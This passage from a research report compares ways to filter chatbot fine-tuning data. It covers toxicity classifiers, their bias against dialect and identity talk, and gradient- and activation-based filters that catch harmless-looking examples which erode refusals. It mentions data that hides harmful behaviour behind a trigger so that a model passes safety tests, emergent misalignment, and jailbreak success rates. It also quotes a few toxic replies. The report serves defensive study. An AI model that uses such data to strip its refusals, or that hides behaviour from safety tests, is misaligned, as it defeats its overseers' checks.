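Removing the pair whose target is the insult avoids this problem. The second pair, where Tom promises to keep a seat, stays in the data with the insult in its context, so the chatbot still receives the insult as input but is no longer trained to write it.

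A stricter rule also applies to the context. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) removed a pair if either the context or the reply triggered their safety classifier, so a pair with a toxic context was removed even if the classifier judged the reply safe. This rule makes sense because people often answer abuse with more abuse. In one removed pair, the reply to "I hate everyone. Acceptable?" was "I accept that I hate you too."

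The same rule removes toxic messages that received a good reply. Suppose a user writes that people from a certain estate are all thieves, and the reply is, "I don't think that's fair. Did something happen?" The filter discards this pair because of the user's message, even though a chatbot could learn a lot from it.

Removing whole conversations keeps the remaining ones intact but discards the most text. One insult from a customer is enough to discard a 30-message support chat, including the messages in which the agent calmed the customer down. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) applies this approach to the part of WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, that a filter had already passed as non-toxic. The researchers dropped every conversation that contained certain toxic strings. To remove one prolific user's chats, they also dropped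 any that mentioned Natsuki, Sayori, Monika or Yuri, four characters from a video game. This would also have removed unrelated conversations that mentioned real people with those names. Since the aim was to train models that imitate users, the filtering probably makes the simulated users more polite than real ones.

Xu, Ju and colleagues filtered by a fourth unit, the author, removing everything by any Reddit user whose posts triggered the classifier more than 12% of the time. They trained small chatbots from scratch on each version of the data and tested them on Reddit contexts.

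| Training data | Share of data kept | Unsafe replies | Unsafe replies after fine-tuning on polite conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 15.9% | Not reported |
| Without toxic authors | 30% | 11.1% | 6.4% |
| Without toxic pairs | 70% | 5.8% | 6.8% |

Removing toxic pairs worked better than removing posts by frequently toxic authors, even though it discarded less than half as much data. Xu, Ju and colleagues suggest that many people occasionally write something toxic, and filtering by author keeps those posts. The advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on polite conversations.

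### A filter applied to 10,000 pairs

Suppose a chat log contains 10,000 pairs, 5% of them toxic, and the filter flags 60% of the toxic pairs and 2% of the non-toxic ones.

| | Toxic | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Removed | 300 | 190 | 490 |
| Kept | 200 | 9,310 | 9,510 |

The filter has removed 300 of the 500 toxic pairs, but about 2.1% of the remaining data is still toxic. For a log with a toxic share t, a filter with recall r and false-positive rate f leaves:

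toxic share after filtering = t(1 − r) / [t(1 − r) + (1 − t)(1 − f)]

With these numbers, that is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.931), or 2.1%. Nearly two in five of the removed pairs were harmless, so a developer who read 100 of them would quickly notice the false alarms. Missed toxic pairs are harder to find. A random sample of 100 kept pairs would contain two toxic ones on average, and about one time in eight it would contain none. Reading 300 is safer because the sample would contain about six on average.

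Lowering the threshold catches more toxic pairs but removes more harmless ones for each toxic pair caught. If it raised recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 10%, the filter would remove 100 more toxic pairs and 760 more harmless ones. The toxic share would fall only to 1.2%.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues found similar diminishing returns in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) when they used Perspective API to filter C4, a large collection of web pages. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model from scratch on each version of C4 and had each continue prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The last two columns show how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

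| Remove documents scoring above | Documents kept | Toxic openings | Harmless openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

The mildest filter removed 15% of the documents and lowered the toxicity rate for toxic openings by 24 points. Lowering it by another 22 points required removing a further 63% of the documents. Human raters agreed that filtering made the text less toxic.

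### Filtering in the Optimus experiments

Cheruvu and colleagues tested filters on dialogue data as the first stage of Optimus, their defence for fine-tuning. They ran three classifiers over the offensive and context-dependent training sets described earlier, removed every flagged pair and trained the chatbots on the rest.

The table shows the results for the Llama-2 chatbot. The numbers of toxic pairs left are estimates that assume each filter caught the same share of toxic pairs as it did in the researchers' separate test of the classifiers.

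| Filter | Offensive pairs left | Response toxicity rate | Context-dependent pairs left | Response toxicity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 50.8% | 2,200 | 59.6% |
| OpenAI's service | 5,370 | 38.0% | 780 | 53.0% |
| Perspective API | 5,740 | 29.0% | 970 | 51.7% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 1,700 | 28.2% | 370 | 44.1% |
| No toxic data to begin with | 0 | 8.8% | 0 | 13.1% |

Every filter helped, but none brought toxicity close to the level seen with no toxic data. Filtering with Llama-2-Chat removed about 86% of the offensive pairs but undid only 54% of the increase in toxicity. For context-dependent pairs, it removed 83% and undid 33% of the increase.

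With every filter, the other two chatbots' rates also stayed higher than when they were trained on small talk alone. BlenderBot came closest to its small-talk rate, with 6.5% on the offensive test after the best filter, compared with 4.6%. BART did worst on the context-dependent test, where the best filter lowered its rate from 79.8% to 52.1%, compared with 10.0% for small talk alone.

The number of toxic pairs left after filtering does not fully explain these results. Perspective missed more toxic pairs than OpenAI's service in both datasets, yet filtering with Perspective produced a less toxic chatbot in all six comparisons. Perhaps the pairs that Perspective misses are milder and have less effect on the chatbot. The classifier that graded the chatbots may also miss the same kinds of reply as Perspective, in which case part of Perspective's apparent advantage is not real.

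### Why a few leftover pairs matter

After the best filter, toxic pairs made up roughly 1.9% of the context-dependent training data, slightly less than in the worked example. The Llama-2 chatbot still gave toxic replies to 44.1% of toxic contexts.

A likely reason is that filtering made toxic contexts rarer but did not change the replies that followed them. All the harmless pairs came from small talk, so any toxic context the filter missed still had a toxic reply. Thousands of polite exchanges about pets and hobbies did little to change how the model learned to respond to toxic contexts. If this explanation is right, leftover toxic pairs should do less damage in a chat log where people often respond well to abuse, provided the filter keeps those responses.

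The chatbots also saw each leftover pair several times. Llama-2 made three passes through the training data, BlenderBot four, and BART eight to ten.

The toxic pairs that remain after filtering are those the classifier failed to recognise. Both commercial services are especially poor at recognising replies that ignore a risk to the user, so these replies make up a larger share of the toxic pairs after filtering than before.

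Even a perfect filter would leave some problems. The Llama-2 chatbot fine-tuned only on small talk still gave some toxic replies, which Cheruvu and colleagues attribute to the base model. Xu, Ju and colleagues recommend filtering the pretraining data for this reason, but a developer who downloads a finished model can't change what it was pretrained on. A toxicity filter would also keep nearly all of a friendly dataset like SAMSum, so it would do little to stop the model from losing its refusals during fine-tuning.

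### Dialect and talk about identity

Cheruvu and colleagues found little loss of conversational quality after filtering. But their harmless data was small talk, which classifiers seldom mistake for abuse. Real chat logs contain dialect, swearing between friends and conversations about race or sexuality, which classifiers more often mistake for abuse.

In the experiments by Welbl and colleagues, filtering made the model worse at predicting every kind of text they tested, but some kinds more than others. The model had predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well before filtering, but did worse on those about women afterwards. Among the ethnic categories, text about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, and predictions for it worsened the most. The model was already worse at predicting tweets in African-American English, and filtering widened that gap. Some of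 the original gap may have come from earlier filtering, since *Data Caricatures* (2025) notes that the word list used to clean C4 removes African-American English disproportionately often.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), describes an experiment closer to ordinary fine-tuning. They further trained GPT-2 on online comments that people had labelled non-toxic. The model became worse at predicting harmless tweets, especially those that were in African-American English or mentioned minorities. They also had models continue versions of the same tweets in standard English and African-American English. In one tweet, the writer confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. The fine-tuned model roughly kept to the subject in the standard English version, but continued the African-American English version with "in a dress because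 I'm in my 60s".

Xu, Pathak and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also mentions minorities, so mentions of them are unusually common in datasets of toxic comments. Removing the comments labeled toxic therefore leaves less text in the dialect and fewer mentions of minorities in the training data. People supplied these labels, so replacing a classifier with human annotators would not necessarily solve the problem.

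Later studies found the same side effect in current pipelines. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering methods described in them. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made vulnerable groups more under-represented in the data.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four pretraining filters and three guard models on web sentences that mention gender or nationality. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, Qwen3Guard classified 68.3% of those about transgender people as unsafe or controversial, compared with 43.6% of those about cisgender people. Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer of both, 38.1% and 21.5%. Two annotators read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, including a film review that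 praised the characters of "a blonde baby dyke" and a drag queen.

The 88.5% is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the two annotators, both linguistics students, agreed only moderately. But the figure suggests that a developer who never reads the removed items could lose a lot of harmless text without noticing.

A newer judge model may still fail to distinguish reclaimed slurs from derogatory ones. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general models on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the communities concerned had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. No system agreed reliably with these labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations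 more than their decisions.

Whether a chatbot should learn reclaimed slurs is debatable. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model should not use them, even where members of a group safely can, because it has no identity of its own. This is a reasonable argument for removing such words from the replies a chatbot learns to write, but a poor one for removing them from users' messages, because a chatbot that has never seen how some of its users talk will understand them less well. A filter that scores only the reply, given its context, can remove reclaimed slurs from replies while keeping them in users' messages.

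Filtering can also distort the toxicity scores used to evaluate the trained model. Welbl and colleagues found that, when Perspective scored text from their most heavily filtered model as toxic, 30.2% of that text contained the word "gay". Their human raters considered most of the highest-scoring text from strongly detoxified models harmless. A developer who responded to those scores with an even stricter threshold would mostly remove more harmless text.

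### Losing examples of how to answer abuse

A chatbot trained without examples of abuse may not respond to it well, and Xu, Ju and colleagues warn that it might repeat the user's insult or endorse it.

They did not test their own filtered chatbots on hostile users, but they did test DialoGPT, whose developers had removed offensive forums from its Reddit training data. Human judges rated 53% of DialoGPT's replies safe on contexts from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, or 62% when the researchers made it write longer replies. A chatbot trained on Reddit without that filtering scored 57%. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways and the test had only 180 contexts, but it provides no evidence that removing offensive forums helped when users were hostile.

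Classifiers often remove replies that could help, since they tend to mistake counterspeech for hate. Anyone restoring good replies from the removed data should be selective. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use counterspeech to harass their opponents, so an angry rebuttal is not necessarily a good example for a chatbot to imitate.

### The case for keeping some toxic data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that some toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to detoxify later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from scratch on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data.

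Their reasoning starts from the way a model stores concepts as directions in its activations. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. They measure the overlap for concept i as:

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are directions of length 1, so the result is 0 if concept i overlaps with no other concept and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more data about it. If toxicity has a clearer direction of its own, a developer can steer the model away from it with less damage to everything else. Welbl and colleagues had earlier found a hint of the same effect. A toxicity classifier built on their most filtered model was somewhat less accurate than one built on the unfiltered model.

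Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on openings from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Step after pretraining | Clean data | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
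| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The model trained partly on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model at first, but less toxic after each of these steps. The benefit was largest when 4chan made up about 10% to 15% of the training data, and shrank beyond that.

Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so its result is less impressive than it looks. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean one. At those settings, the 4chan model scored 14.3 on these openings, slightly worse than the clean model's 13.3, but it did much better on another test set, ToxiGen, scoring 8.2 against 19.8. The result for direct preference optimization is more convincing because it damaged both models' general ability by a similar amount.

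This finding probably does not apply to fine-tuning. The benefit appears only after a later step that reduces toxicity, and for many developers, training on their own chats is the last step. Their case corresponds to the first row of the table, where the toxic data made the model considerably worse.

The models also differed in their earlier training. Olmo-1B had to learn the concept of toxicity from scratch, over more than 20 billion tokens. A finished model has usually been pretrained on plenty of abusive text, so a few thousand toxic chats are unlikely to make the concept much clearer. But they can change its behaviour a lot, because a toxic reply in fine-tuning data is an example of how the chatbot itself should answer, whereas a 4chan post in pretraining is just another document to predict. In Cheruvu and colleagues' experiments, 2,200 such replies more than quadrupled the Llama-2 chatbot's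 toxicity rate on context-dependent cases.

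## Can a filter find harmless-looking examples that weaken safety?

An influence filter can find many harmless-looking examples that weaken safety, because it estimates how training on an example would change the model, whatever the text looks like. These filters have worked best in experiments where researchers mixed known bad examples into harmless data. When the damage is spread across an ordinary dataset, current filters undo only part of it.

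### Why clean text gets through

A content filter scores the text of an example, so it can miss harm that comes from how training on the example changes the model's weights. For example, learning to open a summary with "Maya" may make a model less likely to open other replies with a refusal, even though the summary contains nothing to flag.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, compared gradients to search ordinary instruction data for harmless-looking examples that weaken safety. They found that a small part of the data could weaken safety far more than a random sample of the same size, although none of it was openly harmful.

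At first, He and colleagues ranked examples only by their similarity to harmful answers, and the lowest-ranked examples weakened safety at least as much as the highest-ranked ones. The ranking worked only after they also accounted for similarity to refusals. A plausible score can therefore rank examples in the wrong order, and retraining is the only sure way to check.

### How GradShield scores an example

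*GradShield* (May 2026) starts from a simple definition of harm. Train the model with an example and again without it, and the example's harm is the difference in safety between the two models. For 1,100 examples, that would take 1,101 training runs, before any repeats to average out chance. GradShield replaces all this with a dot product:

score = g(∇L) · ∇S

Here ∇L is the gradient of the example's training loss, g is the optimiser's rescaling of that gradient, and ∇S is the gradient of a safety score. Training moves the weights against the loss gradient, so if the two gradients point in similar directions, the step that lowers the loss also lowers the safety score. A high result therefore predicts that training on the example will make the model less safe.

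Suppose a model has only two weights and the optimiser does no rescaling. An example has a loss gradient of (2, −1), and the safety gradient is (3, 1):

score = 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5

At a step size of 0.01, training changes the weights by (−0.02, 0.01). The safety score then falls by about 0.05, because 3 × (−0.02) + 1 × 0.01 = −0.05. An example with a loss gradient of (1, −3) would score 0 and leave safety roughly unchanged. One with a gradient of (−2, 1) would score −5 and make the model slightly safer.

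The attack success rate can't serve as the safety score because it counts whole replies and has no gradient. GradShield instead gives the model a harmful request and looks at the first token of its answer:

S = logit("I") − logit("Sure")

A logit is a token's raw score before the model turns the scores into probabilities. Before fine-tuning, "I", as in "I cannot", always had the highest logit for the first token in Llama-2 and Llama-3.1. After 10 to 25 steps of training on a set that included harmful answers, "Sure" had the highest logit instead.

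This measure has a weakness because a model can also begin with "I" and then comply. The researchers tested this by making every harmful training answer start with "I can help with this." The attack success rate was 100% without a filter and 7% with GradShield, so the score does not depend entirely on the first word.

### One request instead of many

In theory, the safety gradient should be an average over many harmful requests, but GradShield uses only one. To check this shortcut, the researchers scored 500 examples from five datasets with each of ten requests. Scores from a single request had a correlation of 0.92 with the average from the other nine.

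The correlation is reassuring, but much of it could come from differences between the five datasets, which ranged from SAMSum summaries to openly harmful answers. It doesn't show that one request would correctly rank similar examples from the same chat log.

### Setting the threshold

GradShield then has to decide how many examples to remove, without knowing how many are harmful:

1. Fine-tune on all the data and run a safety test. If the model passes, stop.
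2. Otherwise, use the original model to score every example.
3. Guess a threshold from the spread of the scores and remove every example above it.
4. Fine-tune the original model again on the remaining data.
5. Test safety and usefulness, then lower the threshold if the model is still unsafe or raise it if the model has learned too little.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, reject the dataset.

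To guess the threshold, a program fits the scores with one bell curve and with a mixture of two. If two curves fit much better, it places the threshold between the two groups. Otherwise, it removes examples that score more than two standard deviations above the average, which is about 2.3% of them if the scores follow a bell curve.

Scoring takes about as long as one epoch of training, so the researchers estimate that it adds 25% to the time of a four-epoch run, but this leaves out retraining. If a dataset fails the first safety test, the developer trains for four epochs, scores the examples in about the time of one more, and then retrains for nearly four. The whole process takes more than twice as long as ordinary fine-tuning. If the dataset passes, only the safety test adds time.

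### Results on SAMSum

In the main experiment, the researchers used LoRA to train Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 SAMSum dialogues and 100 harmful examples. They tried three kinds of harmful example: explicit answers to harmful questions, transcripts of red-team chats (in which people try to provoke a model into bad behaviour), and examples that look harmless but are known to weaken safety. They then sent each model 100 requests from AdvBench and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

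| Filter | Explicit harmful answers | Red-team chats | Harmless-looking examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard did nearly as well as GradShield on the explicit answers, so a developer who worries only about those may not need a filter that uses gradients. It did worse on the harmless-looking examples, where the attack success rate stayed at 53%.

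The 29% for OpenAI's service is harder to explain. It should have removed very few of these examples, because their scores looked just like those of ordinary summaries. The content filters' results in this column also varied a lot across the five training runs, with standard deviations of 14 points for OpenAI's service and 25 for Llama Guard. In the middle column, the differences between the three filters are mostly too small to interpret with only 100 requests.

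GradShield kept the model safe without preventing it from learning. With the filter, the ROUGE score rose from 34 before training to between 51 and 53, about the same as without it.

The method needs more rounds of filtering when more of the data is harmful. When harmful answers made up half of a 1,000-example dataset, the attack success rate was 26% after one round and 1% after two. When they made up 90%, the attack success rate was 95% after one round and still 25% after two.

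The harmless examples were all summaries and the added ones were not, so a filter that merely separated summaries from everything else would do well on this test. Ordinary instructions from Alpaca also received low scores, which counts against that explanation, and GradShield worked about as well with news classification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. But in a real chat log, the damaging examples may look much like the examples around them. The experiment also doesn't show whether GradShield could prevent the smaller losses of safety that other researchers found after training on SAMSum alone.

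### Would GradShield remove Tom's insult?

A filter probably can't find these examples reliably. The SAMSum results measure harmful compliance, and the safety score depends on how the model begins its answer to a harmful request. Training a chatbot to tell Maya "You're useless" might hardly change how it begins those answers. If so, GradShield would give the insult a low score and keep it.

The red-team chats show that the two problems can occur separately. The chats include toxic content, but training on them raised the attack success rate to only 16%, far less than training on the harmless-looking examples did. The researchers did not measure how rude the resulting chatbots were.

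A developer could try a different safety score, such as the log-probability of a kind reply to Maya's message about the bus minus the log-probability of an insulting one. The same dot product would then estimate how much each training example encourages insults. This seems worth testing, but GradShield does not test it. For now, a developer with an abusive chat log needs a content filter.

### DataShield and the pull towards compliance

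Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, first examined what training on harmless data changes inside a model. They compared Llama-3-8B's activations on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction for recognising harm, and its activations on harmful answers and refusals to find a direction for compliance. In the middle layers, the two directions were almost unrelated.

After harmless fine-tuning, the model's activations on harmful requests moved much further along the compliance direction than along the other direction. Harmful and harmless requests also remained easy to tell apart in the activations. The researchers conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests but has become more inclined to comply. The evidence fits this account, although a difference that researchers can detect in the activations may not be one the model uses when it answers.

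DataShield, published in June 2026, scores each training example by its pull in the compliance direction:

score = (h_training − h_own) · v

Here v is the compliance direction, scaled to length 1. h_training is the average activation over the training answer, and h_own is the average over the answer the model would have written itself. If v is (0.6, 0.8), h_training is (3, 2) and h_own is (1, 1), then h_training - h_own is (2, 1) and the score is 2. A high score means the training answer is much more compliant than the model's own. This resembles the gap between a model's existing behavior and its new training targets, which Wang, Hu and colleagues proposed as a cause of lost safety.

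The researchers built v from 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, using activations at the layer that best separated the two. Writing a new answer for every training example would be slow, so they estimated h_own from the activation at the end of the prompt. Ranking 10,000 examples took half an hour on one graphics card, compared with 3.5 hours for the gradient method of He and colleagues.

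To test the filter, the researchers took 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly, removed the top-scoring 20%, and trained three models on the rest. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests.

| Model | Training data | Before training | After training, no filter | After training, DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Alpaca | 12.8% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
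| Llama-3-8B | Dolly | 12.8% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Alpaca | 11.0% | 61.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Dolly | 11.0% | 80.5% | 47.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.3% |

DataShield undid more than half of the increase on Alpaca but less than half on Dolly. It beat the rival filters, which removed the same number of examples, so the smaller dataset can't explain its advantage. The unfiltered results in the last row match those printed for Llama-3-8B with a rival filter on all three test sets, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.

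The ranking worked better at the extremes. Llama-3-8B complied with only 2% of the requests after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring Dolly examples, which was less than before training, and with 37% after training on a random 1,000.

### Long, open-ended answers

The examples that DataShield ranked as risky had much longer answers than those it ranked as safe. In Dolly, brainstorming and general or open questions made up much more of the risky group. Classification, information extraction and questions about a supplied passage dominated the safe group. The pattern was the same for all three models.

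Dialogue summaries have more in common with the safe group because they are short and based on a supplied text. This may help explain why, in tests by Springer and colleagues, SAMSum was the least damaging harmless dataset for Qwen3. A chatbot that gives long replies to requests for advice may be at greater risk, although Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test one.

The filter removes long, open-ended answers, which many developers want a chatbot to learn to write, and the study reports no measure of usefulness after filtering. A model trained mostly on short factual answers might look safe partly because it no longer writes enough to be harmful.

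Some of the risky examples were not quite harmless. One explains how to fake a fever to skip school. Another answers a joking question about losing money with an irrelevant passage about a US executive order, then gives gambling tips. A developer who read the top-ranked examples would find some worth deleting for their content alone.

### Removing single words

A long reply can contain both useful and damaging text, and deleting the whole reply wastes the useful part. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, published in March, therefore score every token separately. They use two reference models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and the other on good examples of the task:

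token score = log p_harmful − log p_task

If a token has a probability of 0.4 under the harmful model and 0.1 under the task model, its score is log 4, or about 1.39. The method ranks all tokens in the dataset together and masks the highest-scoring 10%, which leaves them out of the loss. It can therefore mask many tokens in a bad reply and none in a good one.

The researchers also tried masking the first five tokens of every reply. This made the model safer but less useful, because the opening words of a good reply often contain the answer.

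The main measure was how often GPT-4o preferred the filtered model's reply to an ordinarily fine-tuned model's, so 50% means no difference. When the data included openly harmful examples, the filtered Llama-3-8B won 88.8% and 87.5% of comparisons on two safety tests. SEAL, an earlier method that removes whole examples, won 58.2% and 68.8%.

Token-level selection's advantage over SEAL almost disappeared with harmless-looking data. It won 57.6% and 55.8% of comparisons, while SEAL won 51.8% and 55.6%. Its advantage in usefulness was much clearer, at 60.6% to SEAL's 52.4%. Masking tokens therefore looks like a good way to keep more of a dataset, but the case for using it on data that a content filter would pass is weak.

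A filtered model can also win most comparisons against an unsafe model and still be unsafe. In one test, Li, Liu and colleagues left a category of harm out of the harmful reference model's data but included it in the fine-tuning data. The filtered model won 90.8% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, but its attack success rate was still 53.0%, down from 87.6%.

The filter's effect also depends on the reference model. With the weakest of three harmful reference models, the filtered Llama-2 won only 43.8% of comparisons on HEx-PHI against a model trained with no filter, so it was less safe. After two rounds of improvement to that reference model, the filtered Llama-2 won 73.9%.

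### Do high scores mark the right examples?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment and tested influence scores by removing examples and retraining. After training on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
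| Random 20% | About 45% |
| 20% with the highest influence | About 40% |
| 20% with the lowest influence | Almost 55% |

The scores were informative, since the choice of examples made a difference of about 15 points. But removing the most influential fifth lowered the rate by only five points, and training on low-influence examples alone still produced a misaligned model. When nearly every example does some damage, filtering cannot remove the problem without removing most of the data. This may also explain why DataShield left so much harmful compliance after training on Dolly, although a poor ranking would have the same effect.

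Scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that scores worked best on the model used to compute them. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used gradients to separate insecure code from secure code. Given one example of each, the insecure one had the higher score 86.5% of the time for a misaligned Mistral model but only 60.4% for a misaligned Qwen model (guessing would give 50%). A developer who changes the base model should therefore compute the scores again.

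Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Reddy and colleagues calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and compressed them, which let them score 939,343 training examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics cards. They removed the 20% that best matched unsafe answers. This lowered the success rate of GCG, an automated method for finding text that gets a model to comply with unsafe requests, by up to 22%. Choosing examples this way worked better than having a language model judge them. The removed data included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a toxicity filter would not be expected to flag.

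### What these filters depend on

All of these filters need access to a model's internals. GradShield needs gradients, DataShield needs activations, and token-level selection needs token probabilities from specially trained copies. A company that fine-tunes a closed model through a provider's service usually can't compute these scores, but the provider can, and GradShield is designed for such providers.

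The model that computes the scores also has to be safe. GradShield tested scoring with models that had already been trained on some harmful data. As those models became less safe, the filter stopped separating good examples from bad ones, and models trained on its output became harmful. This did not happen when the scoring models had been trained only on harmless data. The filter therefore probably won't work for a developer who starts from an uncensored model.

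GradShield also treats its safety test as definitive, and filters nothing if the fine-tuned model passes. The paper excludes data that hide harmful behaviour behind a trigger or a code, because a model trained on such data could pass the test. Models with more ordinary failures could also pass, including those with emergent misalignment, which often leaves refusals intact. A chatbot that has learned only to insult Maya would pass unless the test included messages like hers and a classifier that recognised insults.

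A test can be too small as well as too narrow. With only 100 requests, a developer could miss a small rise in harmful compliance and so never reach the filtering stage.

### The curvature objection

Springer and colleagues argue that gradient-based filters also miss the effects of curvature. The filters' first-order scores describe the effect of a small step from one set of weights, but an example that was harmless at the start can become dangerous as the gradients change.

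The two-weight model shows how this could happen. The example with a loss gradient of (1, −3) scored 0. Suppose training changes its gradient to (2, −3) but leaves the safety gradient at (3, 1). Its score is now 2 × 3 + (−3) × 1 = 3, so further training on it lowers safety. GradShield would have kept the example because it computes every score only once, from the original weights.

GradShield includes a theorem, but it doesn't show that curvature is unimportant. The theorem averages the score over the weights the model passes through during training, while the practical method uses only the score at the starting weights. The theorem also has an error term that grows with the number of steps times the square of the step size. In the SAMSum experiment, the model took about 400 steps of size 0.0001, so the error relative to the main term is about 0.04 times an unknown constant that depends on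 the curvature.

The experiments suggest that the objection matters more for some datasets than others. GradShield kept the attack success rate at 1% through three epochs of training with explicitly harmful answers and five with harmless-looking ones, so curvature evidently did little damage. Those examples had high scores from the start. The theory of Springer and colleagues is mainly about data whose initial effect on safety is close to zero, such as ordinary summaries, and the experiments have not tested whether GradShield can protect a model from such data.

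Their own results give some support to first-order scores. They trained two models on 100 Alpaca examples that a gradient method had flagged as risky, and on 100 random ones. The table shows the models' harmfulness scores after training.

| Model and method | Random examples | Examples with risky gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | 2.68 | 3.15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, full | 2.92 | 3.68 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | 1.31 | 1.18 |
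| Llama-3.2-3B, full | 1.76 | 3.70 |

The gradients identified more damaging examples in three of the four cases. The overlap score that Springer and colleagues derived from their theory did not clearly separate these examples from harmless data, even with full fine-tuning.

Paulo and colleagues found that correcting for curvature improved their influence scores only slightly. This doesn't refute the objection, because their correction describes the shape of the loss around the final weights, not how the gradients change during training. Reddy and colleagues dropped a similar correction, reasoning that they needed only a ranking, but a correction can also change the ranking.

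One remedy is to recompute the scores at several points during training, and He and colleagues suggest using more checkpoints for this reason. With GradShield, each new set of scores would take about as much compute as another epoch of training. The developer would also have to rescore the examples before the model stopped refusing harmful requests, because the filter can't use a model that is already unsafe to identify which examples to remove.

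## What helps when filtering leaves toxicity behind?

The most effective remedy so far is to train the model on good replies to abuse. Cheruvu and colleagues replaced toxic replies in their training data with safe ones, then trained a Llama-2 chatbot to prefer the safe versions. In 11 of 12 settings it became less toxic than a chatbot trained only on small talk, which filtering alone never achieved. The method isn't designed to keep a model refusing harmful requests, which requires separate training examples.

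### Training against bad replies

Ordinary training can only make a target more probable, so a developer who uses it has to delete toxic replies or accept their influence. The CRINGE loss, which Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes use of them instead. It trains on good replies as usual. For each token of a bad reply, it draws an alternative from the tokens the model considers most probable at that point, and compares the two:

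loss for a bad token = log(1 + exp(s_bad − s_alt))

Here s_bad and s_alt are the logits of the bad token and the alternative. Suppose a model has written "You're" and gives the next token "useless" a logit of 3 and the alternative "okay" a logit of 2. The loss is log(1 + e), or about 1.31. If training lowers "useless" to 0 and raises "okay" to 3, the loss falls to about 0.05. A weight sets how much this loss counts relative to the ordinary loss on good replies.

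Adolphs and colleagues applied this to the Reddit-trained BlenderBot that had given safe replies to only 59.4% of toxic comments. One round of training raised the figure to 94.5%. They then had the model write new replies, used a classifier to label them good or bad, and trained it again on the larger dataset, which raised the figure to 99.9% without making the model's small talk worse.

The 99.9% figure overstates the method's success, because the same classifier labelled the new training replies and scored the final test. The method also did better in a separate check with Perspective API, so the improvement is probably real. But some of the safe replies are odd. The trained model answered a line of obscenities with "I'm sorry you feel that way" and a question about pets, which avoids repeating the abuse but barely responds to the message.

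### Examples of a better answer

Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) built *ProsocialDialog*, a set of 58,137 conversations, to teach chatbots to object when someone expresses a harmful attitude or plan. GPT-3 played that person, and crowdworkers wrote the replies. The workers based their objections on simple social rules, such as "You should look out for others." The instructions they received drew on research about what makes people receptive, including asking a question before criticising and suggesting a better course of action.

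Kim and colleagues trained a chatbot called Prost on these conversations and six sets of ordinary dialogue. One version wrote only a reply, and the other wrote a social rule before its reply. They tested both on offensive Reddit comments from ToxiChat and used classifiers to label the replies.

| Chatbot | Disagrees with the comment | Agrees with it | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 6.6% | 13.8% | 29.6% |
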